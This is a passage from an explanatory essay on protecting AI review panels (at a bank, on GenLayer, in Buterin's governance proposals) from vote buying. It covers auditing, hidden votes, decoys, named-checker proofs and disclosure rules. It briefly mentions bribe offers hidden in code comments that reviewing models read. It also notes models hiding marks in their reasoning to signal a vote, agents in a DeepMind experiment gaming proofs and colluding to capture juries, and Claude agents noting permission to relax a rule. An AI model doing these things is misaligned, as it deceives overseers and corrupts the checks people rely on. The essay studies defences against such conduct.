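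This is a good argument against hiding votes from everyone, but not against hiding them from the vendor, because the bank can still read every vote while the vendor sees only the result. Suppose the panel member from the earlier examples, for whom voting yes costs 10, is a person or firm that would lose a further 1,000 if caught selling a vote. The table uses the payment formula to show what the vendor must promise.

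| | Vendor sees each vote | Vendor sees only the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the votes | 10 | 26.67 |
| Auditors catch one sale in twenty | 60 | 160 |

The one-in-twenty rate is made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Auditing raises the member's expected loss, secrecy weakens the vendor's evidence, and the two effects multiply.

Anyone who might bribe a legislature's members is also entitled to check on them, so a legislature can't easily separate the two groups. A public agency that used an AI panel would have the same difficulty. It could still publish what applies to every case, such as the list of models, the voting rule and the standards, without publishing how each model voted in each case. This would partly meet Transparency International's demand, which is mainly for access to code and data. Publishing the exact prompt is riskier because a vendor could rehearse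 its submission on a copy of the panel, so the agency might show the prompt only to auditors.

Some AI voters do resemble citizens. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes personal models, called stewards, that would learn a user's values and vote for that user on thousands of DAO decisions. The plan would hide voters' identities to prevent bribery and coercion. Even letting a user check how her own steward voted is risky, because she might sell the vote and use the check as proof for the buyer. She could safely test the steward on old proposals instead.

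### What each option costs

The bank has at least eight ways to limit what a buyer learns or to make buying riskier, and it can combine most of them.

| Option | What the vendor can learn | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Full public log | Every vote | None directly, but reviewers may write for their audience |
| Access for auditors only | The result | Everyone else has to trust the auditors |
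| Delayed release | Every vote, but late | Outsiders find mistakes late too |
| Result only, or a noisy tally | The result, and perhaps a rough margin | Outsiders can't tell which model was wrong |
| Random, unannounced selection | Not who will sit, until after the draw | Little, though different panels may reach different verdicts |
| Decoy votes | Votes that may not count | Outsiders can't tell which votes decided the case |
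| Proofs for a named checker | The result | The checker can't prove misconduct to anyone else |
| Forfeitable deposits | Nothing extra | Little, but reviewers may reject good work to protect their money |

A full public log gives outsiders the best chance of spotting a problem, but it also gives every seller a receipt. Some of Google DeepMind's agents, for example, found false proofs by reading the shared library. Restricting the log to auditors removes the receipt unless an auditor leaks the log, so the bank needs auditors who have no dealings with vendors. The bank can also replace vendors' names with codes, so that auditors could still notice that one model always approves vendor 17 without knowing who vendor 17 is.

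Delaying publication protects less than it appears to. Suppose the bank publishes votes after five years, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts, and a seller wants 10% more for each year of waiting. The vendor must then promise 16.11 instead of 10. But if the vendor discounts future payments at the same rate, paying 16.11 in five years costs it no more than paying 10 now. Delay helps mainly because a seller may doubt that the vendor will still pay, and because the vendor can't use votes published that late to improve its next submission.

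Publishing the complete record of one case in a hundred, chosen at random, has a similar weakness, because the vendor can promise a hundred times as much for a yes vote that appears in the sample.

Random selection stops the vendor from approaching the panel in advance. Suppose the bank has a pool of fifty independent reviewers and draws five after each submission. The vendor could still offer 10 to anyone in the pool who is drawn and votes yes. If it can see the votes afterwards, it pays no more than if it had known the panel from the start, but it has to make the offer to fifty people instead of five. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one does rises from 23% with five people to 92% with fifty.

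A deposit provides the 1,000 that a seller stands to lose. Deciding when to take it is difficult because a sale is hard to prove. If the bank took the deposit after every faulty approval, a reviewer who saw a 1% chance of a hidden flaw would expect to lose 10 by approving, and would reject the change unless the fee made up for it. It is safer for the bank to take the deposit only when a sale is proven or when the reviewer fails a duty that the bank can check, such as running the agreed model on the whole submission.

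### Decoy votes

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed sending some voters decoy ballots, which look real to a buyer but don't count. *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots* (Parkes, Tylkin and Xia, 2017) works out how best to distribute them. A voter with a decoy can prove that it is one, but nobody can prove that a ballot is real. So the buyer can't insist on real ballots, and a voter who sells a decoy can prove it was one if her neighbours accuse her of corruption. Voters with decoys have good reason to sell them, since they earn money and use up the buyer's budget.

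In the model, most people prefer "no" and one buyer wants "yes". The buyer can afford a fixed number of ballots and knows how likely each voter is to vote no. He gains most from buying real ballots from people who would have voted no, but they want the highest price. A price high enough to persuade them also attracts everyone with a decoy ballot.

The best defence is to send decoys to the people the buyer would approach first. Suppose 200 people have real ballots. Half are each 90% likely to vote "no" and the other half 60% likely, so on average "no" wins by 150 to 50. A buyer who can afford 80 ballots buys from the first group, changes about 72 votes and wins. With 50 decoys added to that group, a ballot there has only a 60% chance of being a real "no", the same as in the other group. The buyer then changes about 48 votes, and "no" wins by 102 to 98.

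In simulations with 1,000 ballots in total, the best way of distributing decoys protected against buyers with about twice the budget that an election without decoys could withstand. But an election authority that chose recipients by their likely votes might look partisan. Parkes and colleagues therefore tried giving decoys to randomly chosen people who had asked for one, assuming that the buyer's strongest opponents would be the most likely to ask. This worked almost as well. Giving out decoys entirely at random worked worst. If the total number of ballots is fixed, random decoys don't help against a buyer with a small budget, because each one replaces a vote that would have counted.

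They studied a single buyer whose aim was known and left open how to protect against buyers on both sides. They also suggested that similar ideas could apply to economies of AI agents, where asking every agent's opinion every time would be impractical.

The bank could make votes more expensive to buy by hiring ten reviewers and counting only five of their votes, using the other five as decoys. If the vendor has to pay each reviewer 10, each counted vote costs it 20. This works only if the reviewers know whether their votes count. If they don't, and their loss comes from the harm a bad change would do, each expects to lose only half as much and will sell for 5, so the vendor again pays 10 per counted vote. Decoys also don't help against an offer hidden in a code comment, because the vendor pays nothing however many models read it.

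The bank could instead submit decoys, flawed changes it has written itself, and see who approves them. This would expose a careless reviewer, but it would expose one that favours a particular vendor only if the decoy appeared to come from that vendor.

### Proofs for a named checker

Suppose the contractor wants to convince only the bank that the third model voted yes. It can give the bank a proof that either the third model voted yes or whoever made the proof knows the bank's private key. The bank knows that nobody else has its key, so it concludes that the model voted yes.

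If a bank employee passes the proof to the vendor, the vendor has no more reason to trust it than the employee's word, because the bank could have used its own key to make the same proof about a model that voted no. Cryptographers call this a *designated-verifier proof*. Hirt and Sako's voting scheme uses this kind of proof when the authorities tell Alice how they shuffled her ballot.

Named-checker proofs prevent leaks by the checker but not by the contractor, which could also give the vendor an ordinary proof. Preventing that would require running the models inside an enclave that produces only named-checker proofs and hides the votes from the contractor.

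Like the proofs that Alice receives, this one wouldn't convince a judge. If a regulator might need to investigate, the system should make a second proof for the regulator's key at the time of the vote.

### Actions, votes and reasoning traces

The vendor will see whether its change goes live, so the bank gains little by hiding the panel's *action*. The bank should keep a record of what the panel approved and when, and make it public or at least open to everyone affected by the software, because they can't challenge a bad approval they don't know about.

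Outsiders have less need to see individual votes. If each model reviews 1,000 changes in a quarter, the bank can publish each model's approval rate and how many of its approvals turned out to be faulty. A single vote moves the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a vendor can't pick out the vote it wanted to buy, just as Colombian brokers learned little from the totals at large polling stations. The bank shouldn't break these figures down by vendor, because for a vendor with two submissions they would amount to a list of votes.

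It is harder to decide who should see *reasoning traces*, because the person with the best claim to an explanation may also be the most likely to try to buy a decision. A vendor needs to know why its change failed so that it can fix it, and someone whose benefit claim an agency's AI has refused needs an explanation too. The bank could give the vendor a single explanation for the whole panel, listing the problems that a majority found, in standard wording and ordered by line number. This would leave a model little room to hide a mark that shows a buyer how it voted.

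The vendor then won't know whether two of the five models disagreed, information that might have helped it decide whether to appeal. The auditors should keep the full traces because they can contain useful warnings, such as the private notes in which Claude's agents gave themselves permission to relax a rule. But the auditors shouldn't treat an honest-looking trace as enough to settle an investigation.

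### GenLayer's panels

GenLayer is a blockchain project that uses panels of language models to settle questions such as whether a hurricane hit Florida last week. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* describes panels of five "validators", operators who each run an AI model. They decide a case as follows:

1. **Selection.** The system draws five validators at random and makes one of them the leader. According to GenLayer's *Transaction Processing*, those with more money staked on the network have a greater chance of selection.
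2. **Proposal.** The leader works out an answer and shares it, along with its inputs.
3. **Voting.** The others work out their own answers and vote on whether the leader's is equivalent. They submit their votes in hidden form and then reveal them.
4. **Result.** If a majority agrees, the network accepts the answer. If not, a new leader tries.
5. **Appeal.** For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result by paying a bond.

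GenLayer says that random selection makes it impossible for attackers to predict or target the validators in a case. That is fair before the draw, but each validator's vote becomes public afterwards. GenLayer's *gen_getTransactionReceipt* documents a query that returns a case's record, including the validators' addresses and votes. The sample record already lists the addresses of all five validators when they have committed their votes but none has revealed one.

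The sample case took 14 seconds to get from creation to that point, so a buyer would have had almost no time to contact the panel before it voted. But a buyer who had made a general offer in advance could read the votes later and pay the validators who had complied. The votes are published under addresses rather than names, but a validator can prove that it controls an address by signing a message, so the record gives the buyer a receipt for each vote.

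Appeals offer some protection against vote buying. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators join the original group, and their number doubles with each further round. Suppose someone buys three votes on a panel of five, which guarantees the result. If an appeal enlarges the panel to eleven, the buyer needs three more votes from the other eight validators. If each has a 10% chance of approving the bad result by mistake, the buyer's chance of winning falls to about 4%.

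However, someone has to notice the bad result and risk the bond. The original validators also vote again, and by then the buyer knows who they are. An appeal panel of entirely new members would avoid this. They should come from a pool that the parties can't control, because a dishonest coalition captured the juries in Google DeepMind's experiment.

The way validators earn money can also help a vote buyer. TokenPost reports that GenLayer rewards validators who vote with the majority. Suppose the reward is 1, and a buyer promises 1.10 to any validator who votes yes and ends up in the minority. A validator who expects most others to vote yes will vote yes to earn the 1, and one who expects them to vote no will also vote yes, because 1.10 is more than the reward for joining them. If all the validators believe the promise, they all vote yes and the buyer pays nothing. This is close to Dal Bó's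 trick of paying only for the deciding vote, and hiding individual votes defeats both for the same reason.

But rewarding validators for voting with the majority also reveals their votes, because anyone who can see who received the reward knows who voted with the majority. Paying a flat fee for each case avoids both problems, and a bonus for accuracy could depend on many cases at once.

GenLayer can also take part of a validator's stake, but its page on these penalties lists only failures to process a case or an appeal in time, not vote selling. The rules may change, since GenLayer's roadmap from around the start of 2026 describes a network still in testing, with its penalties and rewards unfinished.

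### Buterin's two layers

Buterin proposed a different division between openness and secrecy in a post on X on 2 February 2026. One layer of an organisation would carry out decisions, and another would set preferences and judge the first. The article *Vitalik Buterin outlines new Ethereum onchain governance model* quotes him as wanting the first layer to be "maximally open". It would work like a market that anyone can join and where people lose money on bad decisions. Votes in the second layer would be anonymous, ideally using MACI, and wouldn't depend on tokens, because someone could buy 51% of the tokens.

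ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* describes Buterin's earlier proposal, which preceded the post, for finding good writers and artists online. Members of a small group would vote anonymously on whom to admit, while outsiders bet on their choices. The bettors would search for candidates and risk their own money, but the members would make the final decision. ForkLog adds that a central body could run the first layer in some cases, as long as others could replace it.

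The bank's panel judges other models' work, but it doesn't fit in Buterin's anonymous second layer because it applies standards that the bank has set. The judges in that layer express their own preferences, which is why they can vote like citizens. The people at the bank who write the standards are closer to that layer. The contractor and its models belong in the first layer, where the bank can measure their results and replace them.

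The market would also create new buyers, because anyone who has bet on a verdict gains by influencing it. That makes secrecy in the second layer more important. GenLayer's validators wouldn't qualify for that layer, since their votes are public and their chance of selection depends on their stake.

### Two disclosure rules for the bank

The right rule depends on who could take a bribe. If one company runs all five models, the danger comes from its staff and from text in the submissions. If five independent firms run the models, each firm can also sell its own vote. The table gives a rule for each case.

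| | Panel inside one company | Independent operators paid by the case |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor sees | The result and one combined explanation | The same |
| Who sees individual votes | Auditors, immediately | Auditors, through named-checker proofs |
| Who sees reasoning traces | Auditors | Auditors |
| Who knows which models sat | The operator and auditors | Auditors; the bank draws the panel after each submission |
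| What the public sees | Error rates for each model | The same, with a proof that the count was correct |
| Pay and penalties | Staff who rig the panel lose their jobs | A flat fee, a yearly accuracy bonus and a deposit |

For a panel inside one company, auditing matters more than secrecy. In the earlier example of an employee who rigs the whole panel to pass a bad change, hiding the votes raised the price only from 10 to 10.10. If auditors caught one case in twenty and the employee lost 1,000 when caught, the price would rise to about 61.

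The auditors therefore need to see everything an employee could change, including the model versions, prompts, inputs and random numbers. The system should send them a hash of each log entry as it is written, so that nobody can alter the log later without their noticing. The auditors shouldn't report to the people who run the panel.

The bank should still hide individual votes from vendors, mainly so that vendors can't use them to test which wording works on which model. The bank's own project teams should see no more than the vendors do, since a manager with a deadline may also want to know which model to persuade.

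Secrecy raises the price of buying votes more when the operators are independent, because each firm controls only one vote and the result is weak evidence of how it voted. The operators should vote through a receipt-free system such as MACI, with the bank's auditors as coordinator, so that no operator can prove its vote to the vendor.

The operators may also have reason to distrust the bank. A bank that wants changes approved quickly could stop hiring the strictest operators, and nobody outside would see why. The contract should therefore let the bank drop an operator only for poor accuracy over many cases or for breaking a rule. It should also give an outside auditor access to the same votes. An operator's accuracy should be measured against flaws that came to light later and changes the bank planted, because measuring it by agreement with the other operators would reward an operator for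 following them.

Both kinds of panel need an appeal process, since people who can't see the votes can challenge only the result. New reviewers should hear the appeal without knowing how the original panel voted. For the panel of independent operators, the new reviewers should come from the same large pool, excluding the original five. The company that runs its own panel could use different models and add a human reviewer from outside the team that operates it, because a corrupt employee could rig a second panel as easily as the first.
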